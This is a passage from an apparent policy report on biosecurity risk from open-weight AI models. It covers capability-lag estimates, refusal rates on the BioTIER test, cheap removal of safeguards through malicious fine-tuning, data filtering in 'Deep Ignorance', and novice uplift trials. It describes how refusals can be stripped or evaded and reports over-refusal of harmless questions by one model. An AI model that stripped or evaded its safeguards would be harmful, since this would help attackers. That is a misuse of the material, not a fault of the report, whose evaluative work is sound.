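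OpenAI has an interest in a test that its own model leads, although it gave 50 of the problems to the benchmarking company Artificial Analysis for independent scoring. A plausible explanation for the contrast is that RAND's practice tasks were short, while GeneBench-Pro requires a long chain of correct judgements. If open models are weakest at long, ambiguous work, short tests will make the gap look smaller than it would be in a real project. In OpenAI's 2025 comparison of gpt-oss with o3, o3's advantage was also clearest in longer work.

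### What governments have tested

The US Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), part of the National Institute of Standards and Technology, tests open models by downloading the weights and running them on its own servers, so the developer cannot add filters or change the model during the test. CAISI's *Assessment of Z.ai's GLM-5.2* (2026) concludes that GLM-5.2 was probably the most capable open model when Z.ai released it on June 16, 2026. CAISI found that the model's overall ability was similar to that of GPT-5.2, which was about six months older, and that its cyber ability was similar to that of Claude Opus 4.6, which was about four months older.

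CAISI's assessment used biology mainly to test safeguards. CAISI asked each model sensitive biological questions and recorded whether it answered and in how much detail. GLM-5.2 answered more often than the American models and less often than the other Chinese ones. But CAISI did not check whether the answers were right, so a model that gave detailed but wrong answers would do badly on this test even though it would be of little use to an attacker.

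CAISI also worked on Kimi K3 with its British counterpart, the AI Security Institute (UK AISI). *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026) came out on July 23, a few days before Moonshot was due to publish the weights, and covers only cyber. In a simulated attack on a company network, Kimi K3 completed 17 of 32 steps on average, compared with 11 for GLM-5.2 and 28.5 for the strongest American models. The timing shows that governments can test an open model before its weights are released if the developer first offers it as a service. The two institutes could have assessed biology in the same week, but they did not report on it.

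UK AISI tests biology and reports that models have far surpassed PhD-level experts in some specialised areas of chemistry and biology, but its estimate of how far open models lag behind closed ones is for cyber. UK AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* finds that GLM-5.2 and DeepSeek V4 Pro perform about as well as closed models released four to seven months before them. The lag was six to ten months through most of 2025.

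The non-profit SaferAI tested GLM-5.2 on biology as well as cyber. The Next Web, citing a TechCrunch report, describes the model as "only a few months behind" GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.7 on both, but gives no scores. Claude refused so often that SaferAI could not finish the cyber benchmark on it. Henry Papadatos of SaferAI concludes that "the frontier of capability is not the frontier of risk", since a slightly weaker model that always answers may be more dangerous than a stronger one that sometimes refuses.

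### Why a general lag may not hold for biology

It is tempting to take a general estimate of the lag and apply it to biology. CAISI's method shows why this is risky. CAISI gives each model one number for ability (θ) and each task one number for difficulty (δ), and assumes that

**P(the model completes the task) = 1 / (1 + e^−(θ − δ))**

CAISI estimates each model's ability and each task's difficulty by finding the values that best fit the results of 35 models on 15 benchmarks. A model whose ability equals a task's difficulty has an even chance of completing it, and the chance rises as ability increases. A new open model's lag is how much earlier the best American models had the same ability.

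This is a sensible way to summarise many tests, but it gives each model a single θ for all subjects. If an open model is a year behind closed models in software but level with them in biology, CAISI's estimate of the gap will fall between the two. The 15 benchmarks cover cyber, software, mathematics and general science, so the result depends heavily on a model's coding ability.

CAISI's scores for GLM-5.2 vary a lot by subject. On PortBench, a software test, GLM-5.2 scored 41.7% and GPT-5.5 scored 78.0%. On GPQA Diamond, a set of graduate-level questions in biology, chemistry and physics, they scored 91.4% and 95.5%, a difference within the margin of error, and GLM-5.2 was level with Claude Opus 4.8. A lag of six months describes neither result well. GPQA is too easy to separate these models properly, so the small gap doesn't prove that they are equally good at biology.

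The estimates can be set side by side, with the caution that they concern different open models and different closed ones.

| Subject | Open model | Gap in points | Lag in months | Who measured it, and when |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| General laboratory methods | Kimi K3 | 1 | About 3 at most | Reflection and SecureBio, 2026 |
| High-concern pathogens | Beam | 4 | No estimate | Reflection and SecureBio, 2026 |
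| Rare specialist knowledge | Kimi K3 | 20 | Perhaps 7 or more | Reflection and SecureBio, 2026 |
| Evading DNA screening | Qwen3.5 | 21 | No estimate | Liu and colleagues, 2026 |
| Biology and cyber | GLM-5.2 | No scores given | "A few" | SaferAI, reported by The Next Web, August 2026 |
| Cyber | GLM-5.2 and DeepSeek V4 Pro | No single figure | 4 to 7 | UK AISI, 2026 |
| Cyber | GLM-5.2 | No single figure | About 4 | CAISI, July 2026 |
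| All subjects | GLM-5.2 | No single figure | About 6 | CAISI, July 2026 |
| All subjects | DeepSeek V4 Pro | No single figure | About 8 | CAISI, April 2026 |

The last row comes from Digital Watch's *DeepSeek V4 trails US frontier by eight months, according to CAISI evaluation* (2026). *Five Things* cites Ethan Mollick, who puts the general lag of leading Chinese open models at 6 to 12 months.

General estimates of how far open models lag behind closed ones run from about 6 to 12 months. In biology, the lag looks shorter on general laboratory methods (about three months at most) and perhaps similar on rare specialist knowledge (seven months or more). These two biology figures are the least reliable in the table because each combines two organisations' tests. They still suggest that the type of biological skill matters more than any average. Open models are also further behind on at least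 some long tasks than on common laboratory methods.

The lag matters most when closed models cross a danger threshold, because it indicates how soon anyone could download something similar. OpenAI began treating ChatGPT Agent as High for biology in July 2025. If a lag of four to eight months applied to biology, open models would have reached that level between November 2025 and March 2026. If the relevant skill is more like the rare knowledge in the WCB, they would have taken longer. Testing ChatGPT Agent and the best current open models on the same biology tasks, with refusals removed from both, would settle this better than any estimate in months.

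## Tests of refusals, safeguard removal and data filtering

How much a model helps someone with bad intentions depends on both its ability and how often it refuses to answer, so even an exact figure for the lag in ability between open and closed models would not be enough to compare the help they give. Suppose two models could each answer 60 of 100 dangerous questions correctly. If one refuses nine requests in ten, a user gets about six correct answers from it. If the other refuses one in ten, the user gets about 54, nine times as many.

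If the stricter model has open weights and the user can remove its refusals, the user gets all 60. The help a malicious user gets therefore depends on the model's capability and on which safeguards still work after the user tries to get around them. Users of a closed model mostly have to rely on clever prompting, while users of an open model can also retrain it.

### Refusals across 52 models

SecureBio's BioTIER test measures whether a model answers or refuses. Fifteen specialists with PhDs wrote its 542 prompts by hand and sorted them by who ought to get an answer (Marshall, Medeiros and colleagues, *BioTIER*, 2026).

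| Prompt set | Prompts | Who should get an answer |
|---|---|---|
| Catastrophe Avoidance | 249 | Nobody, except vetted researchers who are testing safeguards |
| Biomedical dual-use research | 149 | Verified scientists, but not the general public |
| Related Biology | 144 | Everyone |

Marshall and colleagues tested 52 models from ten developers, giving each model every prompt ten times. If the developer's filter had not blocked the request, three small language models voted on whether the reply contained the requested information. A reply that gave the information with a warning counted as an answer, and one that gave only generalities counted as a refusal.

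The first two sets contain 398 prompts that a model should refuse to answer for an ordinary user. Claude Sonnet 4.6 refused 96.4% of them and DeepSeek-V3.1 refused 5.6%. The strictest open model, gpt-oss-120b, refused 47.1%, so it answered about 210.

On July 2, 2026, SecureBio retested four closed models with the same prompts and grading. Three had changed a lot within weeks.

| Model | Access | Dangerous prompts refused, first test | Retest |
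|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.8 | Closed | 94.9% | 95.0% |
| Grok 4.20 | Closed | 80.2% | 68.0% |
| GPT-5.5 | Closed | 67.2% | 52.3% |
| gpt-oss-120b | Open | 47.1% | No retest |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | Closed | 45.5% | 73.5% |
| gpt-oss-20b | Open | 37.1% | No retest |
| GLM-5.2 | Open | 33.4% | No retest |

Whether a model is open or closed explains less of the variation in refusal rates than the headline result suggests. In the first round, gpt-oss-120b was slightly stricter than Gemini 3.1 Pro, and Google's older Gemini 2.5 models had refusal rates of only about 9 to 12%. Newer open models have since passed the earlier open-model record of 47.1%. In Reflection's own run of BioTIER, Beam scored 64.6% and Muse Glimmer scored higher still, above GPT-5.5's July score. As released, the strictest open models now refuse about as often as some leading closed models, but none has come close to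 the strictest versions of Claude.

Stricter models can also refuse harmless questions from legitimate users. Most of the 52 models answered more than 98% of the harmless prompts, but Claude Sonnet 4.6 answered only 76.3%. The questions it wrongly refused were mostly close to dangerous subjects. Greater strictness doesn't always have this effect, since Gemini 3.1 Pro became much stricter on dangerous prompts and hardly changed on harmless ones.

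Most of the 52 models answered every prompt on one topic, which SecureBio does not name for safety reasons. Even the four strictest Claude models answered up to 83% of those prompts.

If one model refuses a question, a person can ask another. Only ten of the 398 dangerous prompts drew a refusal from every model in at least seven of ten attempts. DeepSeek-V3.1 alone answered 379, and adding other models raised the total only to 388. SecureBio's *Measuring Biosecurity Safeguard Effectiveness with BioTIER* therefore argues that strict closed models offer little practical security if people can freely download capable, permissive open ones.

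This holds where the open model is about as good as the closed one. Open models seem further behind on rare specialist knowledge, so a refusal from the best closed model may still withhold information that no open model can supply. BioTIER cannot separate these cases because the graders did not check whether answers were correct. Some of DeepSeek-V3.1's 379 answers could mislead a novice. Marshall and colleagues therefore treat the score as an upper limit on the information someone can get by asking directly, not as a measure of uplift.

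They also did not try jailbreaks, long conversations or languages other than English, so a model with a high refusal rate may be less secure than it looks. Several AI companies helped fund BioTIER's development, though Marshall and colleagues state that no funder had a role in the prompts, method or analysis.

### What remains when the refusals are gone

A BioTIER score for an open-weight model describes only the copy that the developer published. The strictest open model in SecureBio's study, gpt-oss-120b, scored 47.1%, but OpenAI had almost eliminated that model's refusals through malicious fine-tuning, so they would give no protection against a user who did the same.

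Refusals still matter for people who use the model unmodified. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* says that many users lack the skill or incentive to remove safeguards, and that the concern is highly motivated attackers. But attackers who lack the skill can use modified versions that others publish.

Guerra and a team at RAND tested several open-weight models in 2026. In an interview about the study, she said the models' capabilities were "quite comparable" to those of frontier models. She also said that removing the safeguards was "pretty trivial and low-cost" and that many capable actors could do it. She did not name the models or give scores, so her account supports the general finding but does not show how large the risk is or which models pose it.

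The *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework* similarly concludes that, across the field, current off-the-shelf safeguards typically fail against the range of changes a user can make to a model. A July 2026 commentary from the Combating Terrorism Center at West Point is more cautious, describing the removal of refusals from the largest models as uncertain and likely, in many cases, to degrade them. OpenAI saw no noticeable loss on a general science test when it removed gpt-oss's refusals, but it had the training system and staff that produced the model. Both accounts could be right if removing refusals takes few resources for someone competent but is easy to do badly.

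Dombrowski, Bowen and colleagues (2025), in *The Safety Gap Toolkit*, set out a way to measure what removal changes. They work at FAR.AI, a non-profit that researches AI safety. Ideally, an evaluator would ask a model realistic dangerous questions and have experts mark the answers, but publishing such a test would itself be dangerous. The toolkit therefore combines two safer measurements:

**effective dangerous capability = share of dangerous requests answered × share of proxy questions answered correctly**

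For biology, the first figure comes from 283 questions about biological weapons. The questions have no published answers, and a grading model checks only whether the tested model complied. The second figure comes from WMDP-Bio, which Meta also used and whose questions are harmless in themselves. The safety gap is the difference between the results with safeguards removed and with them in place.

Dombrowski and colleagues tested safeguard removal on Meta's Llama 3 models, from 1 billion to 405 billion parameters, and on Alibaba's Qwen 2.5. Most of the original Llama models complied with fewer than 5% of dangerous requests, and the modified ones with up to 95%. Removing the safeguards barely changed knowledge scores, which ranged from about 55% for the smallest Llama to about 85% for the largest. The arithmetic below applies those two compliance rates to the smallest and largest Llama models.

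| Llama 3 model | Knowledge score | Result if it answers 5% of requests | Result if it answers 95% | Safety gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Smallest | 55% | 3% | 52% | about 50 points |
| Largest | 85% | 4% | 81% | about 76 points |

The two models look almost equally safe with safeguards in place, but the larger one is clearly more dangerous without them. Dombrowski and colleagues found the same pattern, and the gap between models with and without safeguards widened as the models grew. A developer who tests only the published version would miss the growth in capability because the model's refusals hide it.

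The pattern is more reliable than the exact numbers. A model that knew nothing but answered every question on a four-option test would score about 25% on this measure. Harmless multiple-choice questions are also probably easier than the dangerous requests they stand in for, and Dombrowski and colleagues acknowledge that their estimate may be too high for this reason. Depending on the method, removing safeguards either lowered the quality of answers to harmless trivia questions by 10 to 30 points or hardly changed it, and the losses were smaller in larger models. These results weaken the Combating Terrorism Center's objection somewhat, although the models are now old and only one approached frontier size.

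### Failures in closed models

Closed models' safeguards are imperfect, so it would be unfair to compare a modified open model with a closed model whose safeguards always work. FAR.AI's *AI Security Leaderboard* (2026) reports that safeguards against misuse vary greatly by company and type of risk, among both closed and open developers. Testers found some defences hard to break and others quick and cheap to get around, so an attacker stopped by one model could try another. GPT-5.5's refusal rate on BioTIER fell by 15 points within weeks without any attack.

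Attackers can study an open model's internal workings without anyone watching, and the *International AI Safety Report 2026* warns that this could help them find weaknesses in similar closed models.

Developers of closed models can repair their safeguards after release, as Google did with Gemini 3.1 Pro. In the first BioTIER test, none of the model's refusals came from filters in Google's service, but in the retest almost all did.

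A fair test of marginal risk would compare a modified open model with a closed model that testers had seriously tried to jailbreak. BioTIER tests neither, and the toolkit covers only the first.

### Leaving the knowledge out

Refusal training teaches a model to refuse requests for information it has already learned. Data filtering aims to prevent the model from learning that information by removing dangerous documents before training. Retraining can undo refusals fairly easily, but anyone restoring missing knowledge has to find it and train the model on it.

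O'Brien, Casper and colleagues (2025), in *Deep Ignorance*, tested this idea by training language models from scratch, with and without data filtering. The team came from the research group EleutherAI, UK AISI and the University of Oxford. Each model had 6.9 billion parameters and was trained on 550 billion tokens (fragments of text). All the models had the same architecture and amount of training, so differences in their results should come from the filtering.

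The filter began with a list of keywords. About 91% of documents contained too few of them to need further review. In one version, the team discarded the rest, which removed 8.4% of documents from the main stage of training. In a milder version, they used a small language model during the final stage to identify and keep harmless documents that the keywords had flagged. Filtering used less than 1% as much computing power as training.

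O'Brien and colleagues measured dangerous knowledge with WMDP-Bio, a multiple-choice test. They had to fix it first, because always choosing the longest answer scores 46%, while random guessing should score 25%. They removed questions that other models could answer from the options alone, which left 868. They also made a harder version with 1,076 questions, in which the model judges each possible answer without seeing the others.

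The filtered models scored at about chance on the harder version, with no visible loss in general knowledge or common sense. For comparison, the team used circuit breaking, which developers apply after training to scramble a model's processing of dangerous text. The two methods did about equally well until someone tampered with the models.

| Test | Filtered models | Circuit breaking alone |
|---|---|---|
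| Direct questions | Large reduction in knowledge | Large reduction in knowledge |
| Further training on unrelated text | No recovery | Quickly stops working |
| Further training on related biology papers | Substantial resistance for up to 10,000 steps | Gives way far sooner |
| The prompt contains a passage with the answer | Model uses it | Model mostly fails to use it |
| Related training and a passage with the answer | Model uses it | Model uses it |

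Earlier methods failed within a few hundred steps of retraining. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) therefore describes filtering as more than ten times as resistant as methods applied after training.

"Ten times" refers to the amount of retraining, which was small to begin with. Each of the longest runs in *Deep Ignorance* took about 17 hours on two Nvidia chips, or roughly $100 at an assumed three dollars per chip-hour. Casper and colleagues warn that thousands of training steps may cost only tens of dollars. The filtered models withstood the $100 attack, which earlier safeguards could not, but OpenAI's hypothetical attacker had at least 10,000 times as much to spend. O'Brien and colleagues also expect that other forms of tampering would recover more than theirs did.

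#### What filtering does not stop

The most serious weakness of data filtering is that a user can supply the missing information. O'Brien and colleagues wrote 1,000 questions from the abstracts of biology papers, and the filtered models did well when given the relevant abstract. A model with a search tool could find such text itself. Adding circuit breaking to a filtered model stopped it from using the supplied text, but none of the defences held when the team both retrained the model and supplied the text.

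O'Brien and colleagues reply that a person who can find the right paper doesn't need the model much. This is true for their questions because they chose ones that a non-expert could easily answer with the abstract in hand. Real papers are harder, and a novice may need help to understand one or connect it with others. The 1,000 questions can't show whether the filtered models would give less of that help because they lack the background, or would do well enough with general biology.

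Filtering also seems to work better against some dangers than others. Other teams that removed toxic text from training data sometimes produced models that were easier to provoke into bad behaviour. O'Brien and colleagues suspect that a model can pick up rudeness or a willingness to comply from almost any text, whereas precise scientific facts come from a few documents. If so, filtering can reduce what a model knows about dangerous biology but can't replace training it to refuse.

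They also tried adding false documents about biological threats, hoping this would make the models harder to retrain than filtering alone. It did not help, and it often raised the filtered models' scores. The false documents may have taught the models enough vocabulary to guess better, since multiple-choice scores are only a loose measure of knowledge. *Artificial intelligence and biosecurity* (2026) similarly cautions that a lower WMDP score after attempts to remove knowledge from a trained model does not prove that the hazardous capability has gone.

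The models in *Deep Ignorance* were also weak. The team stopped the main training once the unfiltered model passed 50% on the original WMDP-Bio, whereas Meta measured 86.3% for gpt-oss-120b. The models were not trained to follow instructions and could not process images. A much stronger model might infer some of the filtered-out facts from the biology left in its training data, so the results may not hold for a frontier model.

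### Why gpt-oss showed no effect

By contrast, data filtering seems to have had little effect on gpt-oss's biology scores. Wallace and colleagues report that OpenAI filtered hazardous biosecurity knowledge out of the training data, reusing filters from its earlier model GPT-4o, and cut several biology datasets roughly in half. They expected gpt-oss to do worse on biology than o4-mini, which was about as good at general science and mathematics but had not had the same cut. After they removed the refusals from both models, gpt-oss's biology scores were "not off trend".

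The two results are compatible, mainly because halving a subject is very different from removing it. A fact usually appears in more than one document. If it appears in k documents, and a developer independently removes each with probability r, then

**P(every copy disappears) = rᵏ**

If a fact appears in 20 documents, deleting half the training data at random has about a one-in-a-million chance of removing every copy. A filter that catches 99% of the relevant documents has about an 82% chance. If the fact appears in only two documents, deleting half the data removes both a quarter of the time. These figures are only a rough guide, because real documents copy each other and filters make systematic mistakes. Thinning out biology data would probably leave common knowledge almost intact and mostly affect rare facts, which few benchmarks test.

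OpenAI's comparison also covered different material. OpenAI cut biology datasets in general, while O'Brien and colleagues tried to remove everything close to a particular set of threats. OpenAI's separate filter for hazardous text is more like theirs, but Wallace and colleagues did not test it by training an otherwise identical model without it. They compared two models that also differed in other ways, so a strength elsewhere in gpt-oss could have hidden a small loss from the filter.

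Finally, gpt-oss is a much stronger model than those in *Deep Ignorance* and can reason at length, so it may work out answers that a weaker model would have to remember. *Deep Ignorance* mostly measured recall, so it gives good evidence that thorough filtering can keep specific facts out of a small model. The gpt-oss result gives good evidence that halving broad biology data does little to a large one. Neither shows what thorough filtering would do to a large model. An informative test would train two capable models that differ only in the filter, then give both the same retraining and search tools.

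### Models of genes and proteins

Some developers of open biological foundation models have also filtered out training data on certain viruses to limit misuse. These models learn from genetic or protein sequences instead of ordinary text. A researcher might use one to predict how a change to a protein affects its behaviour.

Wei, Che and colleagues (2025), in *Best Practices for Biorisk Evaluations on Open-Weight Bio-Foundation Models*, found that further training could quickly restore some of the excluded knowledge, and saw signs that the models held some relevant information before any retraining. A plausible reason is that living things share ancestry and chemistry, so the sequences left in the data carry information about those removed. Ordinary text contains fewer such clues to the practical details of virology laboratory work, which may be why filtering worked better in *Deep Ignorance*.

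## Controlled trials with people

A controlled trial comes closer to measuring uplift than benchmarks and refusal tests do, because it measures what people achieve rather than what a model can and will answer. Even a model that does well on a benchmark and refuses nothing could fail to help, because the person using it may ask the wrong questions or fail to carry out the advice. In a trial, researchers randomly assign volunteers to work with or without a model, give both groups the same tasks, and compare how many succeed. The two success rates directly estimate the two terms in the formula for uplift, which a benchmark score does not. A trial is still a proxy, because researchers use harmless materials and usually provide the laboratory.

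Early trials tested only written plans. In a RAND trial published in 2024 by Christopher Mouton, Caleb Lucas and Ella Guest, people planned a biological attack using the internet, either with or without a language model. The two groups' plans did not differ significantly in quality. This result is now mainly of historical interest because the models were far weaker than today's and sometimes refused to help.

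By early 2025, OpenAI's o3 had outscored 94% of expert virologists on troubleshooting questions in their own specialties, but as METR (2026) points out, it was unclear whether a novice could use such a model to do laboratory work that they couldn't otherwise do. In *Measuring skill-based uplift from AI in a real biological laboratory*, Romero-Severson and colleagues (2025) gave some beginners ChatGPT o1 and the internet, and others only the internet, but their pilot was too small to produce a statistically significant result.

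### The laboratory trial

*Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, 2026) reports a much larger trial, run in the summer of 2025. The researchers recruited 153 people with little or no laboratory experience, mostly undergraduates, and paid them to attend 39 four-hour sessions over eight weeks. Seventy-six people could use only the internet, including YouTube, textbooks and scientific papers. The other 77 could also use the leading models from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google, without the safety classifiers that normally block dangerous requests. Everyone had four hours of training in using language models before learning their group.

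The participants used harmless materials to attempt five tasks that together resemble making a virus from its genetic sequence. Nobody taught them the methods or told them which supplies to use. The main measure was how many people completed the three core tasks: growing cells, assembling pieces of DNA and producing a harmless virus. Hong and colleagues registered this measure in advance, and the staff who assessed the samples did not know which group had produced them.

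Four of the 77 people with AI (5.2%) completed the core tasks, compared with five of the 76 without it (6.6%), an uplift of −1.4 percentage points. With only nine successes in total, chance could easily have produced a difference of this size. A standard calculation from these counts gives a 95% interval for the uplift of roughly −10 to +7 points. The trial is therefore compatible with AI either halving or doubling a novice's chance of success.

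The AI group did better on most other measures. In the cell-growing task, 68.8% of the AI group succeeded, compared with 55.3% of the internet group, a difference that narrowly missed statistical significance. The AI group also finished that task about six days sooner on average. When Hong and colleagues split the later tasks into 22 steps, a larger share of the AI group than of the internet group reached each one except finishing the DNA assembly.

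That exception matters a lot because nobody could complete the core sequence of tasks without assembling the DNA. The models' advice was also worst on this task. The AI group made its first requests for materials sooner but was no more likely to request the right ones, because the models frequently gave wrong sequences and recommended the wrong supplies. Joe Torres, one of the trial's senior authors, said in the Hindustan Times article *How AI tools could enable bioterrorism* that the models would often "rapidly produce answers that looked plausible but were wrong".

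### What the 1.4 estimate allows

Because so few people finished, Hong and colleagues also combined the results of all five tasks in a statistical model that allows for differences between tasks and between people. They decided to do this after seeing the data, so it deserves less weight than the measure they registered beforehand. The model estimates the success rate with AI divided by the success rate without it.

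| What the ratio describes | Estimate | 95% interval | Probability that AI helped |
|---|---|---|---|
| Core sequence, from the counts alone | 0.79 | 0.24 to 2.62 | Not calculated |
| Core sequence, from the combined model | 1.32 | 0.69 to 2.35 | 78% |
| A typical task of this kind, from the combined model | 1.42 | 0.74 to 2.62 | 86% |

(Two of the intervals end at 2.62 by coincidence. They come from different calculations.)

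Suppose 20% of novices can complete a task with the internet alone. A ratio of 1.42 would mean that about 28% can complete it with AI. The interval runs from 15%, somewhat worse than without AI, to 52%, more than double the original rate. The two ends would call for very different policies, but values near the middle are more likely. Assuming the logarithm of the ratio follows a normal distribution, the published figures imply about a 13% chance that AI at least doubles success on a typical task.

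Hong and colleagues emphasise the upper end and conclude that average uplift on a task is probably modest. This is fair for novices using mid-2025 models on tasks like these five. They warn against treating the result as a worst-case estimate. Cubing 1.42 to claim that AI nearly triples success over three stages would also be a mistake, because the combined model estimates the core sequence directly, at 1.32, and the help was uneven across its tasks.

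The Frontier Model Forum, an industry body of AI companies, helped fund the trial and had a seat on the advisory board that authorised publication. Registering the main measure in advance and hiding from assessors which group each participant was in left little room for a sponsor to affect the main result, but these steps protect the combined analysis less.

### Bad advice or clumsy hands

Good models may have helped so little because novices lacked manual skill, in which case better models would change little. But if novices failed because the models' answers misled them, the result could soon be out of date.

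Researchers at SecureBio and RAND reviewed the participants' conversations with the models. *Why didn't LLMs uplift novices in the lab?* (Rodriguez, Mak and Admans, 2026) reports that the models often gave incorrect advice, and argues that participants' lack of hands-on skill was therefore not the only barrier. The paper contrasts a mid-2025 model that recommended the wrong DNA fragments and the wrong assembly method with a 2026 model that got both right.

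This fits where the AI group fell behind. But more than half of the internet group managed to grow cells, which the organisers had expected to be hard without a teacher. That result weakens the idea that the need for hands-on skill keeps novices out. Jia, Bostock and Mak (2026) go further in *The Myth of the "Tacit Knowledge" Barrier*, arguing that the simplest route to biological misuse needs only foundational laboratory skills. However, both groups rated YouTube as more helpful than any single model, which suggests that watching someone do the work taught them things that text did not. People who used the models more were no more likely to succeed at growing cells.

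Better advice would probably have raised the AI group's completion rate, but nobody has shown by how much. Someone who picks the right DNA fragments still has to join them, so correct advice in a transcript doesn't show that the person would have finished the task. Repeating the trial with 2026 models would measure the effect much better than rereading the old conversations.

### The computer-based trial

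Zhang, Knight and colleagues (2026), in *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks*, found a much larger effect on work that people can do at a desk. "In silico" means on a computer. Their trial had two groups of participants:

- Ten people without a scientific background, with degrees in subjects such as English, film and psychology, answered written questions over two months. They alternated between having AI and having only the internet.
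- Forty-seven people with technical backgrounds and programming experience worked on longer design and coding tasks. Each worked either with AI or without it.

The available models included o3, o4-mini, Gemini 2.5 Pro, Claude 3.7 Sonnet and, from halfway through, Claude Opus 4. Participants could switch between models and compare their answers. They had up to an hour and a half for most of the written questions and up to 13 hours for the longest task.

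The questions came from eight benchmarks. Five of them, the VCT, HPCT, MBCT, WCB and ABC-Bench, also appear in developers' reports. The other three were LAB-Bench; Humanity's Last Exam, a general test of difficult academic questions; and Long-Form Virology, a design exercise in several parts. The AI group scored higher on seven of the eight.

| Test | Novices, internet only | Novices with AI | Experts, internet only |
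|---|---|---|---|
| VCT | 5.1% | 27.7% | 22.2% |
| HPCT | 10.4% | 41.3% | 31.0% |
| ABC-Bench, Fragment Design | 16.7% | 77.8% | No baseline |
| Long-Form Virology | 58.2% | 53.4% | No baseline |

Zhang and colleagues report that novices with AI were 4.16 times more accurate, with a 95% interval of 2.63 to 6.87. This figure is an odds ratio, which compares the two groups' odds of success (the chance of success divided by the chance of failure). Accuracy itself was about 5% without AI and a little over 17% with it, or roughly three and a half times as high. This is still a large effect, and even the low end of the interval is well above 1, which would mean no effect.

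Novices with AI also beat the experts on three of the four tests that had an expert baseline. On the fourth, the MBCT, the novices scored 25.3% and the experts 32.5%. The comparison favors the novices, because they had up to 90 minutes for each question and the experts had 15 to 30.

The written results come from only ten participants, so one or two unusually good AI users could change the averages quite a lot. Some people in the study already had experience testing language models or writing prompts. The design partly makes up for the small sample because each of the ten worked under both conditions, which allows each person's results to be compared across the two.

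Zhang and colleagues also report that 89.6% of participants with AI gave no sign of difficulty getting past the models' safeguards. This is weaker evidence against the safeguards than it sounds, because most of these questions are harmless enough that models answer them anyway, and a participant who met a refusal might not have written about it. The researchers also used language models to help classify what participants wrote, and this classification wrongly recorded model refusals for 22% of the people working without AI.

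### Why the trials disagree

Part of the disagreement may be due to chance. Expressed as an odds ratio, the laboratory trial's core result is about 0.8, with an interval from roughly 0.2 to 3.0, which slightly overlaps the computer-based trial's interval. But the best estimates are far apart, and there are good reasons to expect a real difference.

On a written test, a novice can get full credit by copying the model's answer. In the laboratory, participants had to apply the advice themselves, notice when something had gone wrong, and succeed at three tasks. Getting four pieces of advice out of five right would earn a good score on a benchmark, but the one wrong piece could ruin an experiment that had taken days.

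The internet was also more useful for the laboratory work than for SecureBio's questions. The laboratory work involved common techniques that many videos and manuals explain. SecureBio's questions concern practical problems whose answers are hard to look up, so novices without AI scored close to zero and AI had a lot of room to help. Long-Form Virology, the one benchmark where AI did not help, is at most weak evidence for this explanation. Zhang and colleagues gave everyone the key scientific paper, so people without AI did not have to search for it, but only about 15 people attempted the task and the instructions left out a section.

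People also differ in how much of a model's ability they use. On the MBCT, a model working alone scored 49.2%, about twice the score of novices with AI. On the HPCT, novices with AI did as well as the average model. Both groups in the trial scored zero on ABC-Bench's Screening Evasion task, although several models score well on it as agents without human help. In the laboratory, 40% of the people with AI never uploaded a photograph of their work, although that is an obvious way to ask what has gone wrong.

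The two results are therefore compatible. By mid-2025, models could greatly improve a novice's answers to hard biology questions, but much of that improvement did not carry over into completed experiments. Neither trial included trained biologists using AI. They would be better at spotting wrong advice and already have the manual skills, so the small effect on novices in the laboratory is weak evidence of how much AI would help them.

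### From closed models to open ones

No published trial appears to have compared an open-weight model with a closed one. The laboratory trial used only closed models and blocked access to all others. In the computer-based trial, people could mix models freely, so the results don't show the effect of any single model. Reflection's trial compared two open models with each other. Meta has said it ran a trial with people for Llama 4 Maverick, but it published no figures.

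People who want to say something about open models therefore have to rely on an inference:

1. Closed models helped novices.
2. Open models now score as well on biology benchmarks as those closed models did.
3. So open models would help novices about as much.

There is good evidence that closed models helped with written work, but only weak evidence that they helped with laboratory work. The chance that they helped in the laboratory is perhaps 80 to 85%, and the effect was probably modest. Anyone who uses the inference needs to specify which kind of work they mean, because a large effect in the computer-based trial doesn't show that there is a large effect in the laboratory.

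The claim about scores is mostly right. The relevant closed models are those of mid-2025, and the best open models of 2026 appear to at least match one of them, o3, on high-concern pathogens and general laboratory methods, though perhaps not on rare specialist knowledge. But evaluators often use text-only versions of these tests, while 60% of the AI group in the laboratory trial uploaded images. Someone using an open model that can't read images would not get that help, however well the model scored on written questions.

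The conclusion is the weakest part, because it assumes that two models with the same score help people equally. The trials are the best evidence against this. Models that beat expert virologists on a benchmark produced no significant gain in the laboratory, and on the MBCT novices using a model achieved about half of what it could do alone. The clarity of a model's explanations, and how well its answers flag uncertainty or request missing details, could matter as much as a few points on a test. Closed services also come with polished apps and research tools, which someone running an open model may have to set up themselves.

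Some differences would favour the open model. A malicious user of a closed service may meet filters that were switched off in the laboratory trial. In this respect, the trial's closed models were more like an open model with its safeguards removed than like the public services. If the safeguards work, the trial may be a better guide to open models than to the public versions of the closed models it tested.

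Current open models probably improve a novice's written answers greatly, since they have similar knowledge to the models tested in the trials and fewer restrictions. Their effect on laboratory work is less clear, because the trial estimate is uncertain and applying it to open models adds more uncertainty. The estimate may also be too low, since the models tested made mistakes that newer ones avoid. Researchers could put the questions from the laboratory trial's transcripts to current open models and have biologists mark the advice. This inexpensive check would not measure uplift, but it would show whether open models still make the errors that seem to have held people back.

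Even a sound inference would give only the uplift over the internet, not the marginal risk that developers claim is small.

### How many people a trial needs

A direct comparison would need far more people than anyone has yet recruited. Hong and colleagues planned their trial assuming that 18.8% of the internet group and 40.4% of the AI group would complete the core tasks. Far fewer did, so the trial had too few successes to detect even quite large effects.

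Suppose the true success rate is 6.6% without AI, as in the trial, and that AI doubles it to 13.2%. The approximate number of people needed in each group is

**n = (1.96 + 0.84)² × [p₁(1 − p₁) + p₂(1 − p₂)] / (p₂ − p₁)²**

where p₁ and p₂ are the two success rates. The 1.96 limits the chance of a false alarm to 5%, and the 0.84 gives an 80% chance of detecting the effect if it is real. Putting in 0.066 and 0.132 gives 7.84 × 0.176 / 0.00436, or about 320 people per group. The laboratory trial had about 76. With that many, it would have missed a true doubling more often than not. Hong and colleagues used a one-sided test, which looks only for improvement, and this would reduce the number to about 250.

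Comparing an open model with a closed one is harder because both groups have AI, so the difference between the groups is likely to be smaller. Halving the difference in success rates roughly quadruples the number of people needed. The last two rows of the table below use invented success rates for the open model.

| Comparison | Success rates | People per group |
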